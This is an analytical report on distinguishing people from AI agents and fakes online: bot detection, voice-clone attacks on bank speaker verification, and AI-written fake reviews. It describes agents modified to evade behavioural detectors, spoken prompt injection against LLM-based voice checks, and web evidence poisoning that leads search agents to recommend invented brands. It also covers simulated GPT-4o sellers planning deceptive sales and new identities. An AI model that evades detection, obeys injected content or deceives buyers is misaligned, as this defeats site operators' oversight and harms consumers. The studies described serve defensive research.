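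DataDome's test doesn't establish its claim that the 65.3% are completely unprotected, because a shop may leave its homepage open to everyone, including search engines, and check visitors only when they log in or pay. Rijo (2026) notes in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that nobody independent has audited the figures. The share of websites that stopped every bot was 8.4% in 2024 and 2.8% in 2025, but DataDome added new kinds of bot to the latest test, so the decline may not mean that websites' defenses have weakened.

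An older academic study also found little blocking. Researchers visited 10,000 popular websites with an automated version of Chrome, and 291 (2.9%) blocked it. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) cite this result in *Detecting Bot Detection* and warn that many studies count websites that load a detection script, whether or not the sites act on what it finds.

### Can agents learn to move like people?

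The agents in FP-Agent did not try to avoid detection. In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do, using recordings of people and AI agents in 21 phone apps. Unmodified agents swiped in straight lines, and their taps lasted almost no time, whereas human taps typically last 0.05 to 0.10 seconds. One agent took 5 to 10 seconds between actions and another 50 to 80, while the underlying model generated the next action. Two trained detectors told these agents from people with at least 98% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

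Zhu and colleagues then gave the agents swipes based on recorded human ones, longer taps and small extra actions to fill the pauses. These changes defeated simple rules. In shopping apps, for instance, the accuracy of a rule based on tap length fell from 98% to 61%. The changes were much less effective against two detectors that combined 24 features of a swipe. When the modified agents ran live, the better one was still right at least 97.7% of the time in every group of apps.

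The extra actions also sometimes changed what was on the screen without the agent's knowledge, so its plan no longer matched what was there. In trip-planning apps, agents with all these changes completed 15% of their tasks, compared with 75% for unmodified agents. Zhu and colleagues' live results don't support their conclusion that agents can become convincingly human-like "without sacrificing performance".

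Still, they also offer a mathematical argument that the advantage could shrink, because no detector can exploit a difference that isn't there. With equal numbers of people and agents, the limit is

**best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × d**

Here *d* measures how much the two groups' behaviour differs. It is 0 if they produce every pattern equally often and 1 if they have no pattern in common. (Zhu and colleagues state their own bound with a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.) If an agent reproduced human behaviour perfectly, *d* would be 0 and even the best detector would do no better than chance.

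But *d* also depends on how much behaviour the detector observes. Suppose each pointer movement is 1.2 times as likely to come from an agent as from a person. One such movement is very weak evidence, but 20 independent ones give a combined likelihood ratio of about 38. Movements by the same visitor aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, detectors like Precursor that follow a whole visit have an advantage over those that check a single click.

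Newer evidence suggests that agents are becoming harder to detect. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test from November in which an agent with both a disguised browser and generated human-like input passed every check the researchers tried, although either disguise alone remained detectable. The timing between actions was still a possible sign of automation. Zhu and colleagues also found timing hard to disguise, but their slowest agent ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and faster models will shorten the pauses.

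Roundtable's researchers expect the opposite trend. In a summary listed alongside Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, they argue that people and language models work under different constraints, and that scaling AI "will only widen this gap". They may be right about how people and models think, but a website can record only clicks, keystrokes and pauses, and a separate program can generate those for whatever model makes the decisions. Behaviour will probably remain good evidence against agents that don't disguise it, but become much weaker evidence against those that do, especially on short visits.

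Zhu and colleagues expect detectors to turn from movements to intentions, and to look for signs of curiosity, distraction and indecision. That might catch an agent that imitates human hand movements perfectly, but it could also penalise a person who knows exactly what they want to buy.

### People and errands that get blocked

The false rejection rate matters most to an honest visitor. Roundtable's *Invisible, continuous verification* reports that Proof of Human has a false rejection rate of 0.2% and detects 98.8% of agents. Even with a rate this low, people can be a noticeable share of the visitors flagged, because they greatly outnumber AI agents on most websites. Rijo reports that people made 73.4% of requests across DataDome's customers, and AI agents made 1.25%. If visits divide the same way, and we ignore other bots, about 11% of the visitors flagged by such a detector would be people.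 With a false rejection rate of 2%, which FP-Agent's test was too small to rule out, more than half would be people.

These errors probably affect some people more than others. The agents in FP-Agent pasted text and never moved the pointer between clicks. A person who fills in forms with a password manager and moves around the page by keyboard may do the same. Data from 56 undergraduates can't show how often a detector would mistake such a person for an agent.

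Privacy tools can also count against a visitor. In Cap's sample verdicts, a visitor whose browser extension interferes with fingerprinting gets a harder puzzle, although the privacy-minded browsers Brave and LibreWolf pass. Mozilla's *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection* explains that the browser's developers record settings such as tracking protection when they measure how often people meet CAPTCHAs, because they suspected that those settings affect the rate.

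Johannes Ullrich of SANS, a security training organisation, added Turnstile to a website and received only a few complaints about false positives, apart from a fault on the login page that has since been fixed. Complaints are a poor measure of false positives, though, because someone who can't get into a website may leave without complaining.

Agents on legitimate errands can be mistaken for attackers. Earlier detectors were designed on the assumption that all traffic was either human or bot, according to *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026). An assistant that logs in to check its owner's order is a bot acting for a human customer, and its login can at first look like an attempt to break into the account (Pogorelec, *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test*, 2026). On the websites of DataDome's customers, AI bots made 11.9 million requests to login pages in January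 2026 and 99.7 million in June. DataDome accepts that some of these requests may have come from legitimate agents but doesn't say how many.

A mistake here can also hurt the agent's owner. The Doubao Mobile Assistant operates a phone's apps for its user. When it tried to work across several apps, it triggered security measures at WeChat and other large platforms. According to Zhu and colleagues, this led to widespread account restrictions.

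Whether such a block is an error depends partly on who decides. Zhu and colleagues argue that platforms have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because agents skip the advertisements that pay for the service. A shop that refuses all agents on purpose hasn't misclassified anyone, even if it loses a paying customer. According to hCaptcha (2026), Amazon has sent Perplexity cease-and-desist letters over its Comet browser. hCaptcha argues that legitimate agents should identify themselves, and accuses some agent companies of evading detection just as criminals do.

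Agent companies have a reason not to have their agents identify themselves. In the Cloudflare test by Wang and colleagues, the only agent that failed to get through was Manus, which appears to have identified itself. A cryptographic signature would let a website tell an honest agent from an impostor, but the website could still use the signature to block the honest agent.

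## Voice as proof of a live, known caller

A telephone line carries no browser fingerprint or pointer movements, so some banks and tax offices check the caller's voice instead. They use speaker verification, software that decides whether a voice belongs to an enrolled person. It is meant to establish identity, but it has also worked as a sign that the caller is human, because for decades there was no practical way for anyone but the customer to say whatever the bank asked for in that customer's voice.

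### From a spoken phrase to a score

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) enrols people in voice authentication during an ordinary call. According to the ATO's *Voice authentication*, the caller enters a tax file number, says "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times, and then answers questions about details the office already has. On later calls, the ATO can use the caller's voice to confirm their identity.

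Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, describe how such systems work. Engineers first train a neural network on recordings of many people. The network turns a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, and training makes the lists for one person's recordings similar to one another. The system stores the embedding from enrolment. When someone calls and claims to be that person, the network makes a new embedding, and the system measures how closely the two match, often by cosine similarity:

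**similarity = (stored embedding · new embedding) ÷ (length of stored embedding × length of new embedding)**

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The caller passes if the score reaches a threshold the operator chose.

The score measures whose voice the audio resembles, not whether a person is on the line. The designers of early systems assumed that the audio came from a live speaker. Kamel and colleagues date the first documented attack to the 1990s, when researchers got past early systems by playing a recording.

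An anti-spoofing detector is a separate program that decides whether speech is live and human or replayed or synthetic. It looks for traces that synthesis or replay leaves in the sound, and it doesn't compare the caller with anyone. A bank that runs both programs would want these results:

| Who or what is calling | Speaker verification | Anti-spoofing detector |
|---|---|---|
| The account holder | Pass | Pass |
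| Another person, in their own voice | Fail | Pass |
| A clone of the account holder's voice | Likely to pass | Fail |

Neither program assesses authority, so an account holder reading out a fraudster's instructions passes both. A customer who has lost their voice and speaks through a synthesiser should fail the detector if it works correctly, even though they are entitled to use the account.

### Why clones get past speaker verification

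In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (January 2026), Hong, Jiang and colleagues measured how often cloned voices pass speaker verification. They trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of real speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. Two of the systems, GPT-SoVITS and Bert-VITS2, turn text into speech, and the third, RVC, makes one person's speech sound like another's. The researchers set the verification model's threshold so that it would accept the wrong person only once in 10,000 attempts.

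| Cloning system | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the real speaker |
|---|---|---|
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |

Two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8 for similarity. The average Bert-VITS2 clone also scores in that range, so a threshold high enough to stop most of these clones would also reject many real customers.

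The 0.01% false acceptance rate comes from people speaking in their own voices, so it doesn't measure how often a system accepts clones. A system that rejects almost all other speakers can still accept a copy of the right voice.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model accepts genuine customers 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 95 ÷ 0.01, or 9,500, against impostors who use their own voices, which is excellent evidence that the caller is genuine. Against Bert-VITS2 clones it is 95 ÷ 82.7, or about 1.15, which is almost no evidence. Even if only one impostor in 100 uses such a clone, the ratio for impostors as a whole drops to about 114.

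The paper's abstract says that clones "can easily bypass commercial speaker verification systems", but according to the methods section, these acceptance rates come from a research model that Hong and colleagues trained on VoxCeleb, a public collection of speech. A bank's commercial product might do better or worse. Although Hong and colleagues list GPT-SoVITS as needing only half a minute to two minutes of speech, they trained the clones they tested on 20 minutes of clean speech. A thief couldn't find that much for many bank customers, but could for anyone who records podcasts.

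### Detectors and unfamiliar synthesis

Hong and colleagues also trained an anti-spoofing detector on real and cloned speech from 30 of the speakers and tested it on 10 others. Its equal error rate was 0.83% when the fakes came from the same three cloning systems used in training, but rose to 24.84% on speech from eight newer systems that were not in the training data.

If a bank ran both programs and their errors were independent, a Bert-VITS2 clone would get past both about 0.7% of the time, and an equally convincing clone from an unfamiliar system about 21% of the time. The bank would also reject a quarter of its genuine callers, which no bank would accept. Relaxing the detector to admit more of those callers would also let more clones through.

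The 24.84% figure is itself uncertain. The test used only 326 clips, 157 real and 169 synthetic, so the detector got about 39 of the real ones and 42 of the fakes wrong. With so few clips, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 31%. Differences in recording quality could also explain some of the rise, since background noise alone raised the detector's error from 0.83% to 16.24% in another test. (Adding noise to the training data brought that down to 2.55%.)

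Some unfamiliar systems cause the detector less trouble. Hong and colleagues ran the same detector on two English data sets from 2021, whose fakes came from older synthesis systems, and its error rates were only 3.48% and 4.59%. They present this as a test of language, but the results also suggest that the detector struggles mainly with newer synthesis, which a well-equipped attacker would use.

### A larger test

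*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition with far more data. Its main test of detectors had 680,774 clips from 737 speakers, with fakes made by 16 methods that did not appear in the training data. The people who made the fakes could try them on stand-in verification and detection programs and adjust the fakes to work better. This test is harder than the one by Hong and colleagues, who did not tune their clones to beat the detector.

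The organisers' speaker verification model had an equal error rate of about 5% against other people's voices and a much higher one against the fake voices. Like the model in the Hong study, it used the ECAPA-TDNN design and was trained on VoxCeleb, so the two studies are not independent evidence about commercial products.

Two detectors that had done well in earlier competitions had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry trained only on the competition's own data reached 8.61%, and the best entry allowed to use outside data reached 2.59%. Most of the strongest entries in the second group used models pretrained on large amounts of ordinary speech.

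A low equal error rate didn't guarantee that a detector would work at a threshold chosen in advance. The entry with the 2.59% error rate accepted every clip, real or fake, at the organisers' threshold, because its scores were between 0 and 1 and the threshold was below zero. Rescaling the scores would fix this problem. But the equal error rate is calculated at a threshold picked afterwards, with the answers known, and a bank has to set its threshold before it knows which calls are fake.

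Wang and colleagues also scored complete systems, which had to reject both other people and fakes. They used a weighted cost that assumes 5% of attempts are fakes and that accepting an impostor is ten times as costly as rejecting a customer:

**cost = 1.58 × share of customers rejected + 0.16 × share of other people accepted + 0.84 × share of fakes accepted**

A perfect system scores 0, and one that accepts everyone scores 1. The organisers' speaker verification model scored 0.687 on its own. Adding one of the weak detectors lowered the score only to 0.681, while the best entry scored 0.076. So a bank that adds a detector may gain much protection or almost none, and it can't tell which without testing the detector against current fakes.

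Results on the same data have kept improving. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a November paper by a company that sells detection, reports an error rate more than 18 times lower than the competition's best, which puts it below about 0.15%. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 methods. Like the best competition entries, it could be trained on outside data.

Other recent detectors still have trouble with particular faking methods. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (October 2026) reports an overall error rate of 3.60%, ranging from 0.48% to 7.74% depending on how the fake was made. The methods with the lowest and highest error rates both clone a voice without extra training on it. Audio compression made less difference, with error rates between about 2.9% and 4.5%. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic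 Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a single model that sorts speech into the right speaker, the wrong speaker and fakes. Some fakes still had scores that overlapped with those of real people, mostly fakes altered to mislead such systems.

All of these detectors were tested on fakes made in 2024 or earlier. The very low error in the November paper is good evidence that a detector can catch fakes made with a wide range of known methods, even after the audio has gone through a real telephone. It's much weaker evidence that a detector would catch fakes from a synthesis system released next month, and Hong's small test is still a reason to expect worse results there.

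Some newer speaker verification systems pass the audio to a language model, which judges in words whether two recordings come from the same person. This may add another weakness. Kamel and colleagues warn that an attacker could redirect the model by putting spoken commands in the audio, a form of prompt injection.

### Real accounts and a fraud that fooled a person

Journalists had shown that voice clones could get past real banks' checks before most of these studies appeared. In 2023 a reporter for Vice used an AI copy of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* mentions this test and a similar one by The Wall Street Journal. In 2024 a BBC reporter got through the voice checks at Santander and Halifax in the same way.

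Unlike the laboratory studies, these tests used the banks' actual systems. But a few successes can't show how often a clone would pass. The reporters were also getting into their own accounts, so they already had any other details the bank might ask for. The banks may have changed their systems since.

A much larger fraud in 2026 differed in that a cloned voice deceived a person. In February, the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. A caller then confirmed the request in what sounded like the voice of a lawyer the chairman knew personally, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). The chairman had his finance department send €95 million abroad, of which about €36 million is still missing, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs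 Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Neither account mentions any voice-checking software.

Kamel and colleagues cite similar frauds as proof that attacks on voice authentication now happen outside the laboratory. But in at least two of their examples, the victim was an employee who believed a voice or a video call. Such cases are good evidence that cloning can convince people, but they don't show how often it fools a voice authentication system.

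### Where a voiceprint still counts

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), was then extending its use of voiceprints. HMRC's *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025) lists five starting dates for enrolment, from 7 July for Pay As You Earn (the system for taxing wages) to 22 November for National Insurance. Four of the five came after Altman's speech. Enrolment is optional, and HMRC says the voiceprint system strengthens security and reduces the risk of fraud.

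In 2017, HMRC started a voiceprint scheme that asked people to say "my voice is my password". It later had to delete the voice records of five million taxpayers because it had collected them without proper consent, according to City AM's *HMRC forced to delete 5m voice recordings after breaching privacy rules*.

Australia also continues to accept voiceprints. In mid-2026 a government website still described a system that confirms people's identity by voice, over the phone and in the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) app (Australian Government Architecture's *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution*). The ATO calls the method "reliable and secure". According to its *Privacy notice voice biometrics*, the ATO sometimes also creates voiceprints when it suspects someone has accessed another person's tax records. A voiceprint may still be useful for that purpose, because it could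 link several calls by a fraudster who doesn't disguise their voice.

It is less clear how much banks still rely on voice checks. American Banker's 2025 article describes "Your voice is your password" as a slogan that many banks once used, but it doesn't name any bank that had dropped voice checks or any that let customers in on voice alone. Stearns Bank told the magazine that it combines biometric login with other factors and with warning signs such as a change of device. In the magazine's survey of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies, a third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, and 20% had no formal plan for such attacks. The survey asked about deepfakes in general, so it doesn't show how many of these institutions accept a voiceprint. In September 2026, PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* still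 described the imitation of voices, faces and behaviour as an open problem for banks.

### One layer among several

The banks replied to Altman that they don't rely on voice alone. Jim Mortensen, a fraud adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, told American Banker that the industry had long known voice ID could be fooled. He recommends combining voice ID with a PIN or security question, a deepfake detector, and signals such as how the customer types.

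Voice checks can still be useful. Most people who try to get into someone else's account may not have a clone of the account holder's voice ready, and speaker verification is still very good at stopping those who use their own voices. Making a clone also takes some work for each victim, which matters to a thief trying thousands of accounts.

But the reply gives little indication of how much protection the voice check adds against someone who has a clone. If the clone passes 82.7% of the time, as Bert-VITS2's did, the voice check stops only about one attempt in six, and the PIN has to stop nearly all the others. The layers also need to fail independently. A thief who has bought a customer's date of birth and address from a data breach may get past several security questions at once, but would still have to confirm the payment in the bank's app.

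Voice checks are attractive partly because they let customers skip other checks. Australian Government Architecture lists less reliance on passwords, PINs and security questions as a benefit of the ATO's system, and HMRC expects its own to save time for callers and staff. If an institution drops its other questions because the voice matched, the voice check replaces checks that a cloned voice couldn't pass.

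A detector can help here, provided the institution doesn't treat an alarm as proof of fraud. Suppose one call in 10,000 uses a clone and the detector wrongly classifies 2.59% of both real and fake speech, as the best entry in the 2024 competition did. In a million calls, it would catch about 97 of the 100 clones but also flag nearly 26,000 genuine callers. Even with an error rate of 0.15%, it would flag about 1,500 genuine callers. An extra question would be a small burden on them, much smaller than being locked out of their accounts.

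## Reviews, votes and accounts that seem to come from people

A cloned voice gets a thief into one account, but a shopping site has a different problem because it combines small contributions from thousands of apparent people into a score. That score helps decide which products appear first and, increasingly, what an AI agent buys. The site trusts the contributors a great deal as a group, though it trusts each of them very little.

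### From many reviewers to one score

The simplest score is an average. Suppose 40 customers give a kettle 3.6 stars on average, and the seller adds *k* fabricated five-star reviews:

**new average = (40 × 3.6 + k × 5) ÷ (40 + k)**

If a product has 40 honest reviews averaging 3.6 stars, 20 fabricated five-star reviews raise the average to 4.07. If a competitor posts 20 one-star reviews, the average falls to 2.73. The one-star reviews have almost twice the effect because 3.6 is further from one than from five. With 4,000 honest reviews, either change would take 2,000 fabricated ones, so products with few reviews are the easiest to manipulate.

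An average rating is informative because chance differences between reviewers, such as a faulty kettle or a generous mood, tend to cancel out. The typical error of an average is the spread (standard deviation) of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026), Lerman, Rigbi and Dover report a spread of 1.47 stars on Trustpilot, a site for reviewing businesses, so 40 independent ratings would have a typical error of about 0.23 stars. But 40 reviews by one author all lean the way the author wants, and adding more of them doesn't remove that bias.

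The average rating is therefore reliable only if the reviewers are independent and have really used the product, and human-sounding text is not evidence of either. Someone the seller pays to praise the kettle is human but not independent. A customer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a truthful complaint is still reporting a real experience, even though the chatbot supplied some of the wording.

Rankings based on votes need votes from independent people for the same reason, as Digg's managers discovered. AI review summaries, which Amazon and the electronics shop Newegg are adopting, extract points that many reviews have in common, according to *How Cross-Cue Inconsistency Weakens the Adoption of AI-Generated Review Summaries*. The wording of reviews therefore affects a summary more than it affects an average rating. If 20 fabricated reviews all call a kettle quiet, shoppers may read in the summary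 that customers find it quiet.

### Telling real reviews from machine-written ones

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked 288 adults in the UK to judge 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews. ChatGPT-o1 wrote the other half, with instructions to vary the length, keep a casual tone and make some spelling mistakes. Seven language models then judged the same reviews three times each.

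| Judge | Overall accuracy | Real reviews judged real | Fakes judged fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.8% | 65.8% | 35.8% |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 50.0% | 100% | 1.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | 89.3% | 9.3% |
| Grok-3 | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 48.0% | 84.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 48.0% | 86.7% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.0% | 38.7% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.6% | 80.0% | 6.7% |

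(Gemma's overall accuracy looks like a mistake in the paper, since the other two columns imply about 43%.)

People judged 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the fakes to be real. A "real" verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.02, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. They were also overconfident, with an average confidence of 67 out of 100.

Most of the models scored 50% by labelling nearly everything real, which Meng and colleagues call "veracity bias". Grok-3 labelled every review real in all three rounds, and scored 50% only because half of them were. ChatGPT-o1 recognised its own fakes in one judgment out of 75. On a site where one review in ten is fake, a model that always answers "real" would be right 90% of the time but catch no fakes. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception. It labelled most of the real reviews fake, but with only 50 reviews, its low score could be due to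 chance.

The models seem to have treated length as a sign of authenticity. They classified longer real reviews correctly more often (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect) and longer fakes correctly less often (−0.47). This rule worked poorly here because the fakes averaged 66 words and the real reviews 36. People relied more on the star rating and were suspicious of glowing reviews, which helped them catch five-star fakes but also made them reject honest praise.

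The study used one product category, one generator and models that are now old, but its result for people fits earlier research. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse authors of using AI, cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was 50 to 52%. But it also cites a finding that people who write with language models every day identify AI-written non-fiction accurately. Meng and colleagues found no such advantage for people familiar with the models, perhaps because a short review contains few clues.

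### Detectors trained for the job

None of the seven models had special training for this task. A classifier trained on labelled examples can do far better, at least on text from generators represented in its training data. *An Optimized Machine Learning Classifier for Detecting Fake Reviews Using Extracted Features* (2025) reports 95.4% accuracy on 3,286 product reviews. The classifier missed 61 of 1,223 machine-written reviews and wrongly flagged 90 of 2,063 human ones. A human review was therefore about 19 times as likely to pass as a machine-written one, compared with a likelihood ratio of 1.02 for the people in the Meng study.

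Classifiers can be less accurate on text from new generators, just as voice detectors can be on speech from new cloning systems. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested classifiers on reviews of scientific papers. The best one caught 99.9% of one kind of AI-written review, with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. When its training data left out one version of Llama, detection of some AI-written reviews fell to 87.5%. When the data left out a Qwen model, detection stayed high but false alarms rose to 11.5%. The classifier worked well on text from GPT-5 and Gemma 3 without having been trained on either, but a site can't know in advance which new model will cause it to fail. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found similarly uneven results with text from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

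Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would penalise a customer who used a chatbot to write an honest complaint, and would pass a paid reviewer who wrote without one. Review sites can learn more about whether reviewers are independent by looking at how accounts behave as a group. If several accounts review the same obscure products within the same few hours, that is suspicious however well each one writes. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) describes a detector that combines review text with the links between accounts and products and the timing of each review. Against one type of fake profile run by AI agents, it scored 10.9 percentage points higher than the best text-only method. Its average F1 score across five types of attack was 0.87, so it still made a fair number of mistakes. Genuine customers can also post reviews in a burst, for example after a television programme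 features a product.

Social networks face the same choice between judging posts and judging accounts. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* describes a classifier trained on pairs of replies to the same message, one from a person and one from a model, so that it couldn't rely on the topic. The paper concludes that AI replies still differ from human ones. But a person may post AI text, and an automated account may copy human text, so a flagged reply is only indirect evidence of a social bot (an automated account that poses as a person).

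### What purchase verification proves

Meng and colleagues conclude that any review system is open to mechanised fraud unless it relies on trustworthy purchase verification. A "verified" label links a review to a transaction the site can confirm. It is good evidence that someone paid, but it doesn't establish that the buyer was independent of the seller, used the product or wrote the review.

A seller can get around the check by secretly refunding a buyer in return for praise, or by buying its own product through other people's accounts. Much of the check's value comes from the cost of doing this, which is far higher than the cost of getting past a CAPTCHA. Suppose a kettle sells for $20, costs $6 to make and ship, and carries a $3 marketplace fee. Each refunded purchase then costs the seller $9, so the 20 fabricated reviews in the earlier example would cost $180. Without the check, AI could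 write all 20 for a few cents.

Lerman and colleagues used the label to look for AI-written reviews on Trustpilot without having to recognise any. Their data cover 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024, of which about 60% are verified. They reasoned that a cheaper or better language model should affect unverified reviews more, because those are easier to fabricate. They therefore compared how the two groups changed between the week before and the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices or released models:

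**effect = (change in unverified ratings) − (change in verified ratings)**

The result was −0.017 stars. The share of one-star reviews rose by about a third of a percentage point, and the share of five-star reviews fell by almost half a point. New models, rather than price cuts, accounted for most of the change.

Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms are using AI more to attack competitors than to praise themselves. This is plausible because Trustpilot's average rating is 4.18, so a one-star review moves a typical score almost four times as far as a five-star one. They add that Trustpilot's filters, which remove about 6% of reviews as fake, may catch self-praise more easily than attacks.

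The evidence that AI caused the shift is weaker. Lerman and colleagues found no significant change in the length of reviews or their similarity to one another, although they had expected AI-written reviews to be more alike. Better chatbots may also have made it easier for genuine customers to complain. With only ten dates, one of them a week before Christmas, an unrelated event such as a wave of late deliveries could have affected the result. AI-written reviews could still be common despite the tiny effect, because the method detects only sudden changes in reviews that got past the filters.

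Verified reviews have their own bias. Even before the OpenAI announcements, unverified reviews were about one star lower than verified reviews of the same company. Some of the gap may come from companies inviting their happiest customers to leave verified reviews.

### What the law forbids

US and UK law both focus on whether the reviewer and the experience are real, not on who or what wrote the text. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews, in effect since October 2024, forbids businesses to create, buy or sell reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. It also forbids trade in fake followers and views, including bot-generated ones, when the buyer wants them for commercial influence.

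In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has prohibited submitting or commissioning fake reviews since April 2025. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the law, can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

A customer who uses AI to describe a real purchase breaks neither law. The laws are harder to enforce against a seller that operates from abroad and changes its name every month. A court in Hangzhou, China, ruled instead against two companies that ran AI tools for writing fake product recommendations. It ordered them to stop the service and pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in damages, according to the OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026).

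### Agents that shop by the stars

AI agents tend to follow product ratings more closely than people do, who may distrust a high rating or prefer another product anyway. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep, Ma and colleagues had agents built on 17 models choose between two similar products in an online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. For 14 of the models, a higher rating made the agent 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to put a product in the cart. The effect was 62 points for GPT-5 and 81 for o4-mini, but only 5 points among 30 people who faced the same choices.

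Following the rating may be reasonable, since the agents had no other instructions about what their user wanted and nobody had forged the shop's ratings. But an agent that sees only the score can't tell a forged rating from an honest one, and small differences in rating mattered nearly as much as large ones. Four fake five-star reviews are enough to put the kettle with 3.6 stars ahead of one with 3.7.

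Cherep and colleagues also added messages to product pages, such as a claim that more than 50,000 customers had bought the item. When ratings and prices were equal, the ten messages they tried raised the rate at which GPT-5 chose a product by an average of 53 points. For ordinary pairs of products, the effect was 13 points, compared with 10 points for people. Such claims matter most when little else separates two products. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that popularity claims made agents' shopping choices less reliable.

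Fake reviews can lead chatbots to recommend a product that doesn't exist. In March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed an industry insider inventing a smartwatch called Apollo-9. Its advertised features included "quantum-entanglement sensors", according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). The insider published AI-written reviews under the names of fictional consumers, along with endorsements from fictional experts. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several were, according to China Media Project's *ai poisoning* (2026).

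Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this kind of deception in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. Ten agents searched a collection of about 72,000 real web pages and 770 added pages about invented brands. Across versions of the test, the added pages ranged from bare assertions that a brand was good to claims supported by ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback. The table shows how often four of the agents recommended an invented brand after coming across it. In some runs, the researchers warned the agents to be cautious about what they read.

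| Model | Bare claim | Apparent corroboration | Bare claim, with warning | Apparent corroboration, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |

Across all ten agents, the warning raised the share of runs with a successful independent check from about 2% to 17%. The checks were equally common in the simplest and most elaborate versions, but warned agents recommended the invented brand 29% of the time in the simplest version and 39% in the most elaborate. The extra support fooled them even though it all came from the same source. Because the experiment added this support all at once, it can't separate the effect of invented customers from that of invented certificates.

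One possible defence is to count repeated claims only once. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) describes a system that merges review claims about a product's features, so that repetition and vague praise have less influence on an agent's ranking. But merging claims could also discard useful evidence, because 50 separate customers who report the same broken hinge are much more convincing than one.

### When the ratings are honest

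Sellers can cheat buyers even when all the ratings are genuine. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. Only actual buyers could leave ratings, so there were no forged reviews. Sellers still passed off low-quality goods as high-quality ones in an average of 45.8 sales per run, about 13% of the total. Ratings appeared only after a delay, and a seller about to leave the market had no reason to care about them. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans, all of them intended to exploit this, and 63% planned to return under a new identity.

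A second version of the market let sellers back a claim with a deposit. An honest sale of a high-quality item earned a seller $4, while a low-quality item sold as a high-quality one earned $6. A buyer could challenge a backed claim for $1, and a seller who had lied then lost the $8 deposit. If *p* is the chance of a challenge, honesty pays better when

**4 > 6 − 8p**

which holds when *p* is above one in four. Deceptive sales fell to 14.0 per run, about 3% of the total. The deposits helped much less when the researchers told sellers that a price war was under way. In that test there were 8.0 deceptive sales with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Each version ran only five times, with one model that is now old.

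The deposit works without anyone knowing whether the seller or the buyer is human. But it needs a claim that someone can check after the sale, so it suits "this kettle holds two litres" better than "customers love this kettle".

### Invented people and a human maintainer

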